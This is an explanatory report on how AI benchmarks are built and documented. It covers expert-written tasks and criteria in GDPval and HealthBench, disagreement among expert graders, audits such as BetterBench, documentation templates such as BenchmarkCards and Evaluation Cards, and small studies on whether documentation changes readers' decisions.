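Domain experts can choose a benchmark's tasks. For GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, OpenAI recruited people with an average of 14 years' experience in 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and estate agents. These experts based 1,320 tasks on work they had done (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Other experts reviewed each task five times on average, checking whether it was typical of the job and whether a colleague could complete it with the information provided.

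Experts can also write the marking criteria. For HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar benchmark for China. A criterion might require the answer to tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. A computer scientist could write that criterion but probably couldn't write one about a rare drug interaction.

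To grade answers in GDPval, experts compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. In HealthBench, a language model grades the answers using the physicians' criteria.

Finally, experts can check that the metric measures what matters. The 11 physicians who reviewed *PhysicianBench* (2026), a set of 100 tasks with electronic health records, had to judge whether the medicine was right and whether the marking criteria were appropriate and complete. GDPval shows why this is useful. Its main metric is how often experts prefer a model's work, so every loss counts the same. When OpenAI asked other experts to look again at tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work as acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that includes wrong diagnoses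 and insults to customers. A buyer like Martin would care more about that 3% than about the main metric.

Experts can define a test's tasks too clearly, though. They gave all the necessary background in GDPval's prompts, but part of a professional's job is to work out what is needed. When OpenAI shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse. The benchmark also leaves out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, private data or conversations with colleagues, which make up a good deal of most jobs.

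Involving experts doesn't make a developer neutral. OpenAI's HealthBench Professional has 525 tasks selected from 15,079 conversations between physicians and AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that OpenAI's own product scored 59.0 and physicians' written answers scored 43.7, and cautions that OpenAI built the benchmark. The physicians' score is valuable because a model's score of 48 would look poor without it. But the gap could mean that the models give better advice, or that physicians write shorter answers and so meet fewer criteria. The official scoring adjusts for length, which can influence automated marking, as *InclusionMed* (2026) points out. *MDIA* (2026), which reports a diagnostic system's results on the same test, treats such scores as technical evidence that can't replace trials with clinicians.

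A conflict of interest doesn't always favour the developer. OpenAI developed GDPval, but the best model in the first published results was Claude Opus 4.1, from its competitor Anthropic.

### When experts disagree

Two GDPval experts who judged the same work agreed 71% of the time. To calculate this, OpenAI gave each verdict a number H, which is 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two experts is

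1 − |H₁ − H₂|

so opposite verdicts score 0, and a tie against a win scores 0.5. Two people who chose winners by tossing a coin would average 50%, which makes 71% less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. That's close to the human figure, but only because the human figure is fairly low.

Physicians also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 such judgements by 186 physicians and found that they were split in 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians guessing at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases. The actual agreement rate of 77.5% is only moderately higher.

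Excluding unusually strict or lenient physicians would hardly help, because differences between individuals explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks. Incomplete questions mattered more. Physicians were split in 28.0% of cases when a question lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain and 13.4% when the medical evidence itself was uncertain. They apparently agreed less on how a model should handle missing information than on how it should handle uncertain evidence.

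This suggests that developers could reduce disagreement by adding the missing details to the questions. Borgohain and Mariathas didn't test this, and the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation. Complete questions would also be easier to mark but less like real use, because people leave out symptoms when they describe an illness, as Bean and colleagues' trial showed. Developers could instead leave the questions incomplete and give credit to models that ask for the missing details. But HealthBench already has such criteria, and physicians were split on 30% of those cases, the highest rate for any group of criteria.

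Some of the disagreement may be random. Nobody asked a physician to mark the same case twice, so the researchers can't tell how often physicians would disagree with themselves. And 94% of cases had exactly two graders, so when physicians disagreed, there was usually no majority view.

Developers could at least disclose disagreement among experts by publishing agreement rates, and report separate results for the criteria on which experts agree. For a buyer, a model that fails those criteria is a clearer risk than one whose answers match one physician's judgment but not another's.

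### Who can afford experts?

Comparing two pieces of work in GDPval took an expert more than an hour on average. For its published results, OpenAI ran each model three times on 220 tasks and had three experts grade each attempt, or 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, that's about a year's work for one person. The total time may have been lower, since experts could rank several models' work in one sitting, but few universities or hospitals could do this for every new model.

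Automated grading can save money. OpenAI offers its GDPval grader to the public but doesn't consider it a full substitute for experts. The grader, which is based on one of OpenAI's stronger models, agreed less well with experts on work by those models. Amsterdam's team used three language models to judge honesty, after checking several combinations against human judgements. Such a check may need only a few hundred expert judgements, rather than the thousands needed to mark everything by hand.

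PhysicianBench shows that a fairly small expert panel, in this case 11 physicians, can be useful. But its 100 tasks cover 21 medical subspecialties, so some of the physicians probably reviewed work outside their own field.

Money also influences whose expertise shapes a benchmark. HealthBench's physicians have practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, but the benchmark's criteria are in English and don't cover guidelines specific to China. Smaller languages and poorer health systems are less likely to get their own benchmark. Amsterdam had to fall back on translated football news, even though it has its own AI staff.

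### Can a narrow benchmark help more than one buyer?

The more closely a test fits one hospital, the less useful it may be to another. If every buyer had a separate benchmark, few buyers would have enough models to compare or enough money to keep the test up to date.

Broad benchmarks have the opposite problem. OpenAI said that HealthBench includes both lay people and health professionals, but *ClinConsensus* notes that HealthBench doesn't report how many conversations belong to each group. A clinic that wants a chatbot for patients therefore can't tell how much of the overall score comes from conversations with professionals. ClinConsensus reports that 1,496 of its own 2,500 cases were written for professionals. The two benchmarks also combine marks differently. HealthBench lets strong points make up for weak ones, which is closer to what Lena needs. ClinConsensus requires an answer to cover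 a minimum amount, which is closer to Martin's concern that one serious gap can spoil a good letter.

Labelling benchmarks by user would help buyers find a suitable one. *InclusionMed* sorts health benchmarks by intended user and by the ability they test. It lists HealthBench Professional and PhysicianBench under health professionals, the first as a test of reasoning and the second as a test of carrying out tasks. Martin could use these labels to rule out benchmarks meant for patients, but not to find out whether any benchmark covers discharge letters.

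Developers can also share a method instead of a finished test. *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a workshop with journalists that led to a prototype "cookbook" for evaluations in their field. The difficulties included access to data and differences in context, and the researchers expect other professions to face them too. Amsterdam has published its code, so another Dutch city could replace the sentences from Amsterdam's letters with its own. A second hospital could keep the definition of a dangerous error and the marking rules from Martin's benchmark, and supply its own notes and nurses.

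## How well do benchmarks document their intended interpretation, and do the proposed templates help?

Since 2024, researchers have audited the documentation of dozens of benchmarks and found large gaps, especially about how uncertain a score is and who should rely on it. It's harder to tell how many benchmarks properly explain how to interpret their scores, because the audits usually combine this with other qualities or measure something similar. Three recent templates could make such explanations more common, but only one has a separate field for uses that a score doesn't support, and developers can leave it empty.

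### How BetterBench scored 24 benchmarks

In 2024, Reuel and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks for BetterBench, including MMLU, GSM8K and version 0.5 of the MLCommons safety benchmark. Each benchmark got 0, 5, 10 or 15 points on each criterion that applied to it. At least two of the researchers reviewed every benchmark independently, using only what its developers had published, and then had to agree on the scores. Three of the 46 criteria match the advice that Hardy and colleagues drew from their interviews:

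| Points | Interpretation of scores | Use cases and personas | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No comment | No description | No author has a background in the field, and nobody consulted outside experts |
| 5 | The developers acknowledge that scores need interpreting but give no guidance | The developers acknowledge that these are important | The developers mention the need for expertise without details |
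| 10 | They explain how to interpret or use scores, or how not to, but not both | Partial description | They consulted experts but don't explain what difference it made |
| 15 | They explain both | Full description, including the cultural and geographic context | An author has a background in the field, or the developers explain how experts influenced the design |

Developers earn points for including a statement, whether or not it's accurate. They would earn 10 points for claiming, without testing it, that scores above 85% on the invented public-administration benchmark indicate readiness for government offices, and 15 if they added that nobody should use the scores to choose a medical chatbot. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether a benchmark measures what it should would take in-depth analysis by experts in each field, which they didn't attempt.

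The criterion for experts is also easier to meet in some fields than in others. A programming benchmark gets full marks on it if one of its authors is a programmer, even if hospital managers will read its scores.

The paper gives average scores for four stages of a benchmark's life: 10.8 for design, 10.1 for documentation, 9.6 for maintenance and 6.2 for implementation. Reuel and colleagues consider an average of 10 or more reasonably good. Interpretation, personas and expert involvement all count towards design, so the 24 benchmarks seem at first to have done fairly well on them, though the paper doesn't give a separate average for any of these three criteria.

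But the design score averages 14 equally weighted criteria, so a benchmark with full marks on 13 of them and nothing on interpretation would still score 13.9. To find out whether a particular benchmark explains its scores, readers have to open its entry in BetterBench's online database, which breaks the score down by criterion, with an explanation for each.

The paper singles out two criteria on which benchmarks did badly. They averaged 5.62 for reporting statistical significance and 3.75 for including a script that lets others repeat the published results. Fourteen of the 24 benchmarks had neither repeated runs of the same model nor any measure of uncertainty. A good interpretation statement includes this information, so most of the benchmarks failed on this point.

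### MMLU, GPQA and a well-documented benchmark with problems

Reuel and colleagues contrast MMLU, which had the lowest score (5.5), with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, which scored 11.0. They point out that model developers report results on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

These two numbers may have nothing to do with interpretation. Reuel and colleagues call them weighted averages, a term they otherwise use only for a benchmark's usability score, which combines implementation, documentation and maintenance but not design. MMLU also had the lowest design score, though, so its developers probably didn't explain its interpretation especially well.

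Version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark received the highest design score, but its developers later found problems that could give people a false sense of safety. A benchmark can therefore document its purpose well and still have serious flaws as a test.

Reuel and colleagues also applied their criteria to BetterBench itself, as a kind of benchmark for benchmarks. For the criterion on interpretation, they cite their paper's warning that the assessment isn't enough to decide whether a benchmark suits a concrete use case. The BetterBench home page doesn't repeat this warning, and it presents the database as a way for users to analyse how appropriate benchmarks are for their specific contexts. Users can also filter the database by star rating. Someone who goes straight to the website could easily rely on the stars in the way the paper advises against.

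In the abstract on the conference's website, Reuel and colleagues mention 40 criteria and 25 benchmarks, but the full paper has 46 criteria and lists 24 benchmarks by name. The project's website also gives 46 and 24. People can suggest new benchmarks for the database or ask for a re-assessment, so the scores online may no longer match those in the paper.

### Broader reviews

Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers, looking mainly at how researchers define an ability, turn it into a task and support their claims about it. Only about 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. In BetterBench, 10 of the 24 benchmarks (42%) had repeated runs or some measure of uncertainty. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because BetterBench gives credit for simply repeating a test and covers popular benchmarks that may have had more attention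 from their developers. In both reviews, though, most developers published scores without showing how much they could vary.

The review is better evidence about whether developers can support their claims than about whether they explain them. Developers can define "reasoning" carefully and still not say who should rely on the score. But if they haven't defined the ability being tested, they can hardly write a useful interpretation statement, because nobody could check what the score is supposed to show.

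*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* describes BenchRisk, a project that comes closer to the question of how people interpret scores. Its researchers analysed 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark can lead someone to a wrong or unsupported conclusion, along with 196 precautions. They scored each benchmark on comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity, and all 26 carried significant risk on at least one of these qualities.

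The intelligibility score is about whether people can understand the evidence a benchmark provides. A correct result can still mislead readers who don't know what a number refers to or how far they can generalise from it. Benchmarks score higher if their developers took precautions to make such misunderstandings less likely or less harmful. The score therefore reflects researchers' judgement of the precautions rather than how many readers understood a result, and a precaution that looks sensible to a researcher may not help a busy procurement officer.

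### Sixteen resources and the people they are meant for

*Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) distinguishes source users, whose texts and judgements go into a benchmark, from target users, whose needs the scores are supposed to reflect. For a medical benchmark based on licensing exams, the source users include the people who wrote the exam questions. The target users might be doctors in a rural clinic, whose work may be quite different from the exam.

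Two annotators examined the papers, dataset pages and code repositories of 16 resources. For each topic, a resource got 0 points if the documentation didn't cover it, 1 if it contained an explicit statement, and 2 if readers could inspect the details, for instance in a data field or a scoring rule. The results were:

| Topic | At least mentioned | Inspectable |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content came from | 100% | 100% |
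| Target users or context of use | 100% | 0% |
| How scoring treats valid alternative answers | 75% | 69% |
| Who labelled the data or wrote the answers | 56% | 0% |
| Web addresses, languages or countries of the sources | 38% | 31% |
| Spelling, date and measurement conventions | 25% | 6% |

The result for target users is less damning than it looks, because the scoring doesn't separate good interpretation statements from passing mentions. Suppose a developer writes, "Use these scores to compare research models. Hospitals shouldn't rely on them." This is clear and useful, but it would probably earn only 1 point, because it gives readers no mechanism to inspect. A passing reference to "researchers" would also get 1 point, so the audit can't show how many of the 16 have a good statement. A developer might earn 2 points by labelling each question with the type of user it represents, which would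 let a clinic look only at results for questions from patients.

Five of the 16 resources are huge collections of captioned images, not tests with questions and answers. Leaving them out wouldn't change the finding, because every resource got 1 point for target users. A bigger limitation is that ten of the other 11 date from 2022 or earlier. Six of the 11, including MMLU, are also among BetterBench's 24. Documentation may have improved in newer benchmarks without showing up in either audit.

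Nayeem and Rafiei also tested the effect of scoring rules that are public but too strict, using DROP, a reading test with an official scoring program. They took correct answers and changed only the spelling or the way a date or time was written, such as "19:00" for "7 pm". When they scored these answers by exact match, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.3%.

The 95% confidence interval for this drop runs from 36 to 92 percentage points, so its size is very uncertain. The experiment included only answers that could be rewritten this way, so a model's score on the whole test would probably fall much less. Still, a model that follows British conventions could lose marks on DROP for correct answers, and a buyer would learn this only by reading the code or seeing a warning.

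Such warnings are rare, and only a quarter of the 16 resources that Nayeem and Rafiei studied mentioned their conventions at all. In all 11 text benchmarks, most of the conventions that could be classified were American, from 62% in a medical test to 94% in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Fewer than 8% of TruthfulQA's questions contained any of the conventions, so the effect on its scores may be small.

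### Three templates, field by field

Templates could help by reminding developers what to write and by putting the information in the same place each time. The first of the three, *BenchmarkCards* by Anna Sokol and colleagues, describes a benchmark in 30 short fields. Despite the almost identical name, it's separate from the six-question card that Raman and colleagues use to list a test's assumptions.

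In *Eval Factsheets*, Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025) propose 27 questions in five sections. They work at Meta, which also develops models. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assemble cards automatically from existing records. Each card combines a description of a benchmark with the results that organisations have reported for it. Reuel also led BetterBench.

| | BenchmarkCards | Eval Factsheets | Evaluation Cards |
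|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 30 fields | 27 questions | 28 fields |
| Intended use and users | Goal, audience and tasks | Purpose, such as research or model selection | A note on who or what the benchmark is intended for |
| How to interpret a score | A guide to score ranges and what they mean | No separate field in the published examples | One sentence on the metric, plus warnings about missing details and conflicting scores |
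| Unsupported uses | Separate field | Part of "Known Limitations" in the published examples | A note on the main caveat, plus anything carried over from an existing benchmark card |
| Retirement | No field | No separate field in the published examples | Whether the benchmark is maintained, deprecated or superseded |
| What developers must complete | Only the sections relevant to their benchmark | Some of the questions | Nothing |

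BenchmarkCards comes closest to an interpretation statement, because it asks both how to interpret the scores and which applications or interpretations would misrepresent the benchmark. But developers are expected to skip sections that don't apply, so one who can't think of a misuse could skip this one. Bordes and colleagues make some questions mandatory, but they prioritize the information others need to repeat a test.

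Eval Factsheets includes a useful question about a benchmark's purpose, which the other two templates lack. The possible answers are developing a model, selecting one, deciding whether it's ready for deployment, and research. The distinction between selection and deployment is close to that between a relative and an absolute reading of a score. A buyer who sees that a benchmark's purpose is "model selection" has at least a hint that a high score doesn't mean a model is good enough. Bordes and colleagues published factsheets for three benchmarks, none of which has deployment as its purpose.

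Bordes and colleagues also include human and chance performance among the comparisons that give a score meaning. Developers filling in BenchmarkCards report baseline results from established models or systems, so they could complete the template without mentioning that guessing gets 25%.

### What people write in the fields

Having the right field in a template doesn't guarantee useful content. Sokol and colleagues published an example card for BBQ, which tests whether a model's answers reflect social stereotypes. Under out-of-scope uses, the card lists "Deploying models without addressing biases". This is reasonable advice about models, but it doesn't warn against any particular use of a BBQ score. A more useful entry would be, for example, that a good score in English doesn't show that a model is free of prejudice in Dutch or treats job applicants fairly. The card does mention under limitations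 that BBQ covers only certain kinds of bias and US English, but readers have to work out for themselves which uses of the score this rules out.

The interpretation field has a similar problem. Readers of the BBQ card learn that higher accuracy means better performance and that a higher bias score means more reliance on stereotypes, but not what counts as a low score or whether a small difference matters.

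Other projects also use "interpretation" in this narrow sense. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes Every Eval Ever, a shared format for evaluation results that includes information on how to interpret the scores. Evaluation Cards draw on this format, and their summary for non-technical readers reduces the metric's details to a sentence such as "Higher scores rank higher". That sentence doesn't help a policymaker decide whether 88% is good enough for drafting letters.

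The factsheet for HumanEval, a programming test, is much better, even though the template has no separate field for unsupported uses. Under known limitations, Bordes and colleagues write that the test isn't suitable for judging the quality of production code because it doesn't check style, documentation or security. They also say it isn't suitable for assessing complex system design or comparing programming languages, since all 164 problems are small and in Python. A manager choosing a coding assistant could act on these warnings because they identify plausible mistakes and give the reasons, which matters more than the heading they appear under.

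Their factsheet for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, is less reliable. It describes a set of 80 questions but also a "continuous arena" with a leaderboard that changes every week. The latter seems to describe Chatbot Arena, a related project that the factsheet lists as a similar benchmark. The difference matters because a model developer can prepare for 80 fixed questions much more easily than for whatever the public asks next. Bordes and colleagues completed all three factsheets themselves, although the benchmarks came from other institutions. MT-Bench's developers would probably have noticed the mistake.

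### What published results leave out

Evaluation Cards also provide the broadest data so far on how organisations report scores. By June 2026, Reuel and colleagues had collected about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They grouped the results by model, benchmark and metric, and checked whether the reports contained the minimum needed to repeat each test. For most tests, this meant only the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, and the maximum answer length. At least one required detail was missing in 96.5% of the groups.

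Model developers reported fewer of the basic settings than independent parties did. Across 180 combinations of a model and a benchmark for which both had published results, the developers' reports included none of these settings, while the independent reports included an average of 17%.

Benchmark developers can't fix this by writing better interpretation statements, because the missing details depend on whoever ran the test. But these details affect even simple comparisons between models. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a mathematics test, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. If a buyer saw 98.9% for GPT-5 in one place and 92% for a rival in another, GPT-5 would look better, but the rival would have looked better if the buyer had seen the 84.7% score instead.

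Such conflicts seem to be common where anyone can check for them. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than the 5% threshold for a warning. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the threshold doesn't account for sampling error. For 98.2% of model-benchmark combinations, only one party had reported a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with.

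In the same project, Reuel and colleagues report that documentation for the median benchmark was only 10.7% complete, or three of the 28 fields. This figure depends heavily on whether a benchmark has an automatically generated card. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one, so the median benchmark is probably one without a card. The low figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that developers explain almost nothing about their benchmarks.

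In GPT-5's results, the benchmarks with a card were 93% complete and those without one were 11% complete. A developer could spend five pages of a paper explaining how to interpret a score, and the benchmark would still look almost undocumented if nobody had turned the paper into a card. The low figure is therefore better evidence that the information is hard to find in one place than that it doesn't exist.

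MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has content in 26 of the 28 fields. This high completeness shows only that a person or software entered information. Like BetterBench's points, it doesn't show that the information is correct or would prevent misuse of the benchmark's scores.

### Who fills in the cards?

Sokol and colleagues want benchmark developers to complete their own cards. To get started, they had a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, draft 100 cards from published papers. They then asked the benchmarks' authors to check the cards and received 25 replies. Ten authors said everything was correct or needed only minor clarification. Others corrected the size of a dataset, the description of a method or the source of the data, and some thought the listed risks didn't apply to their benchmark.

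A buyer couldn't detect mistakes like these. With only 25 replies, most of the 100 drafts probably went unchecked, and the authors who replied may have been the ones who care most about documentation. Newer language models would presumably make fewer errors, and a model can gather limitations scattered across a paper, a website and a code repository. But if the developers never considered what their scores don't show, even a newer model has to leave the field empty or make something up.

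A later automated system, which builds on Sokol and colleagues' template, produced the 211 cards in the Evaluation Cards collection. It drafts each card from papers and online repositories, then checks the draft for factual consistency. This is the widest documented use of the template. It shows that other researchers find the format useful, but not that benchmark developers have adopted it. Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that adoption depends on what becomes normal in the field and that nobody is clearly responsible for keeping the cards up to date. Bordes and colleagues provide forms and completion guides that they hope developers will use, but don't report how many have.

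Reuel and colleagues made every field in Evaluation Cards optional because they thought compulsory forms would put people off, as earlier documentation schemes had. The cards show which information is missing but don't give a grade or pass mark. Showing these gaps may embarrass some developers into disclosing more, though a developer can also ignore a gap that nearly every competitor shares.

Evaluation Cards have a field for whether a benchmark or model is still maintained, deprecated or superseded. The software doesn't extract this information from other sources, so developers have to supply it, which would take a minute. In June 2026, the field was empty for every benchmark in the collection. This is an early sign that developers volunteer little information, but the system was new and many may not have known that the field existed.

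## Does documentation change what readers conclude and decide?

Researchers have hardly studied whether people who read about a benchmark's limits choose AI systems better. The most direct study asked ten people what they thought of an example documentation card. Experiments with other kinds of documents and labels suggest that people often notice information they are shown and that it sometimes changes what they choose. But labels can lower trust without clearly changing behaviour, and extra detail can make people trust a system more than they should.

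### From the page to the purchase

Suppose a hospital manager is considering a chatbot for patients. The supplier's brochure mentions that the underlying model named a relevant condition in 95% of test cases. The test's developer has published a statement explaining that no patients took part and that people who used similar models did much worse. Five things have to happen before this statement improves the manager's decision:

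| Link | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The statement exists | The developer writes and publishes it | The developer leaves the field empty |
| The manager sees it | The manager finds and reads the relevant sentence | The brochure gives only the score |
| The manager understands it | The manager realises that 95% describes models working alone | The manager takes "no patients took part" for a note about privacy |
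| It changes the conclusion | The manager stops expecting 95% of patients to get a useful answer | The manager assumes that this hospital's patients will do better |
| It changes the decision | The manager asks for a trial or looks at other products | The hospital has already committed the money |

The overall effect can be small even if each link holds fairly often. If 60% of the managers who would otherwise misuse the score see the statement, 70% of those understand it, half of those change their conclusion and half of those change their decision, the statement prevents about 10% of the misuses (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5). These figures are invented, but they illustrate why strong evidence about an early link isn't enough to predict decisions.

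The statement could also lead readers to dismiss a score that suits their purpose. A second hospital might only want to compare how much several models know about common conditions, and the score may be good enough for that. If both hospitals dismiss the score after reading the statement, the first avoids a mistake but the second loses useful evidence. A fair test of documentation would therefore check whether readers rely less on a score where it doesn't suit their purpose and keep relying on it where it does.

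None of the studies below varied a benchmark's documentation and then recorded which AI system people chose. In 2026, Sadeghi and colleagues were still calling for controlled experiments on the leaderboard changes their participants had proposed, including a user manual.

### Ten users and one example card

The user study in *BenchmarkCards* comes closest to answering this question, because it showed people documentation for a benchmark. Sokol and colleagues interviewed ten people who had evaluated models, for 30 to 45 minutes each: six PhD students, two postdoctoral researchers, one designer and one person in technical sales. Participants first described how they look for benchmarks and what they find difficult. They then read an example card, and the interviewers considered whether it would have solved those difficulties.

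A large majority of respondents said that cards like this would help them select and understand benchmarks. One liked how concise the card was, and another said they had rarely seen so much detail on Hugging Face. More than half suggested adding sample questions and comparisons with similar benchmarks.

Sokol and colleagues conclude that the cards support better decision-making, but their interviews can't establish this. Every participant saw a card, so there was no comparison group, and none had to make a choice that could turn out right or wrong. They discussed which benchmark to run, rather than which AI system to buy. All ten already had experience of evaluating models, and someone without it, such as a hospital manager, might find the same card baffling. People also tend to be kind about a prototype when its designers ask for their opinion.

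One participant's comment suggests a weakness in the format. The participant would read the overview first, and said that learning what the data were would be enough to decide whether the benchmark was useful. The overview is the template's second field, while unsuitable uses are the twelfth and the guide to interpreting scores is the twentieth. Someone who reads this way could decide before reaching either of the fields meant to prevent misuse.

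The 25 replies from benchmark authors are poor evidence of whether a newcomer would understand the cards. Authors can tell whether a card describes their work accurately, and one called theirs clear and well organised, but they already know how to interpret their own benchmarks.

People's approval of a tool can be a bad guide to its effects. The health workers in Kano praised a language model's advice, but it did not make their testing better targeted. Documentation could likewise be popular but ineffective.

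A stronger study would be fairly easy to run. Sokol and colleagues describe two cases that would work as test questions. A social media company that wants to reduce offensive text should choose the benchmark RealToxicityPrompts, and a researcher checking a question-answering system for bias should choose BBQ. Half the participants could work from the cards and half from the original papers, and the researchers could record how many participants in each group chose correctly and how long they took.

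Other projects have also asked readers how they want scores presented. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that LMArena rankings vary considerably between sets of users' prompts. They designed an interactive leaderboard that lets people look at these sets separately, and studied how ten people would use it to select a model. They suggest that it can help people interpret rankings more critically, which is plausible but hard to establish with ten people. For Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people in technical, development and policy roles, and built separate displays for researchers and policy readers. In Amsterdam, similar interviews led to the simple ratings in *From Values to Benchmarks*.

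*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) describes a public website with an "AI Nutrition Label" that summarises one model's results in plain language. Readers who want more detail can compare models by topic or look up individual metrics, including whether anyone has validated them. The design draws on research in psychology and user experience. It sensibly serves readers with different levels of knowledge, but the familiar format could lead them to trust a weak measurement as much as they trust the figures on a food label.

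### Engineers with and without a datasheet

A datasheet describes where a dataset came from, what it contains and what it is suitable for. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, ran a randomised experiment to test whether datasheets help people notice ethical problems. The 23 participants worked with machine learning or were studying it, and averaged three and a half years' experience.

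All participants received the same assignment from a fictional chain of jewellery shops that wanted to recognise repeat thieves and suspicious behaviour on its security cameras. They also received 171 photographs, about 71% of which showed men and 89% of which showed people who appeared to be white. A system trained on such photographs may make more mistakes with women and people who aren't white. Eleven participants also got a datasheet, which disclosed that the source of the photographs was heavily white and male and that the people in them might not have agreed to their publication.

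Participants worked for about 25 minutes and said their thoughts aloud. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions about their plans and asking directly about ethical or legal issues only later. This is when participants first raised an ethical issue:

| First mention | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| While working | 7 | 4 |
| In answer to a general question | 1 | 3 |
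| When asked about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

Ten of the eleven people with a datasheet read at least part of it, and the one who didn't was the only participant who never raised an issue. Three complained about its length and moved on, but returned to it when they had questions about the data. This is an encouraging sign that people will read documentation, but Boyd had handed them the datasheet and was watching them work, whereas a buyer who sees a score in a brochure has to go looking for the documentation.

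The experiment also provides weak evidence that documentation changes what people notice. If the datasheet had no effect, a difference at least this large in its favour would arise about 15% of the time. Of the seven people in the datasheet group who raised an issue while working, four first did so when reading the datasheet, two when reading the assignment and one when looking at the photographs. Everyone in the other group could name a problem by the end of the interview, so the datasheet may have reminded people of things they already knew, which a question from a colleague might also do.

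Two participants' reactions to the datasheet are relevant to how an interpretation statement should be written. One was reassured at first that the datasheet existed, taking it as a sign that others had already discussed the ethical concerns. This participant then read it critically, but a busier person might not have. Another read the whole datasheet, dismissing much of it as irrelevant, but then reached the statement that nobody had analysed the effects on the people in the photographs. "Now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable," the participant said. This is only one person's reaction, but it supports the advice that developers should openly admit what they haven't checked.

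Boyd couldn't compare the two groups' decisions, because participants made few without prompting. Four participants considered replacing the dataset, and all four had a datasheet. The datasheet may have led them to consider it, or it could be a coincidence, since participants proposed many different remedies. One participant without a datasheet considered stopping the project.

The proposals also show that people can notice a problem without finding a good solution. Some participants wanted equal numbers of photographs from each group, while others wanted to match the US population or the shops' customers. Two considered digitally darkening the skin of white people in the photographs, though one of them soon realised that this was probably a bad idea. Similarly, an official who learns that a benchmark covers only American English could run a local test, or could subtract a few points from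 the score and buy the system anyway.

### Model cards and downloads

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether documentation affects how often people download models. In November 2022, one of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The cards averaged almost 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after they got the cards with those of 92 similar models that didn't get new cards.

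The researchers published the cards in two batches, a week apart. Average weekly downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, almost the same as the 2.4% rise in their comparison group. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of their comparison models did not change significantly.

Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but it fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both batches, so it doesn't easily explain why only one of them rose. The second batch had 16 models, so a few that happened to become popular could account for much of the increase. The experiment suggests that documentation may attract users, but it needs repeating with many more models.

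Even a reliable increase in downloads wouldn't show that people made better choices. The cards described each model's uses and limits, and download counts can't show which part mattered. Someone might download a model because the card explains how to install it, while a reader who learns about its limits might decide against it. The documentation would have worked for that reader but reduced downloads. If the main purpose of an interpretation statement is to stop unsuitable uses, an effective one might also make a product less popular.

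If documentation brings in users, developers have a commercial reason to write it, but not necessarily to include warnings. Liang and colleagues also examined 32,111 existing model cards and found that 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations. Among the sections on how to use a model, 8.1% mentioned uses to avoid.

### Does it matter what accuracy people are told?

A benchmark score is a claim about how often a system is right, so experiments on stated accuracy come close to testing the fourth link. In these experiments, participants do a task with help from an AI system, and researchers vary what they tell participants about its accuracy.

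*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) tested how people used a machine learning model's predictions to spot deceptive writing. Some participants saw only the model's prediction, and others also saw a stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 87%. Trust fell as the stated accuracy fell, but not by much. Even people told that the model was right 50% of the time trusted its predictions more than people who saw no accuracy figure did.

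A coin toss would also be right 50% of the time in a choice between "genuine" and "deceptive", so participants had no reason to rely on the system after seeing this figure. Perhaps they didn't make the comparison, or took the figure as a sign that someone had tested the system properly. Either way, publishing a poor score may reassure people more than publishing none. This also strengthens the case for printing the score expected from guessing next to every score, although the experiment didn't test whether that helps.

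The effect may not be general. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), another experiment on deceptive writing, guidelines combined with a statement of accuracy didn't significantly increase trust. This doesn't rule out a small effect, and because the two were combined, one could have cancelled out the other.

In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), people judged whether faces were computer-generated, with help from a system that was right either 60% or 90% of the time. The researchers told some participants the system's true accuracy and falsely gave the rest the other figure, with 50 people in each of the four groups. Participants agreed more often with the 90% system, even when they believed it was right only 60% of the time.

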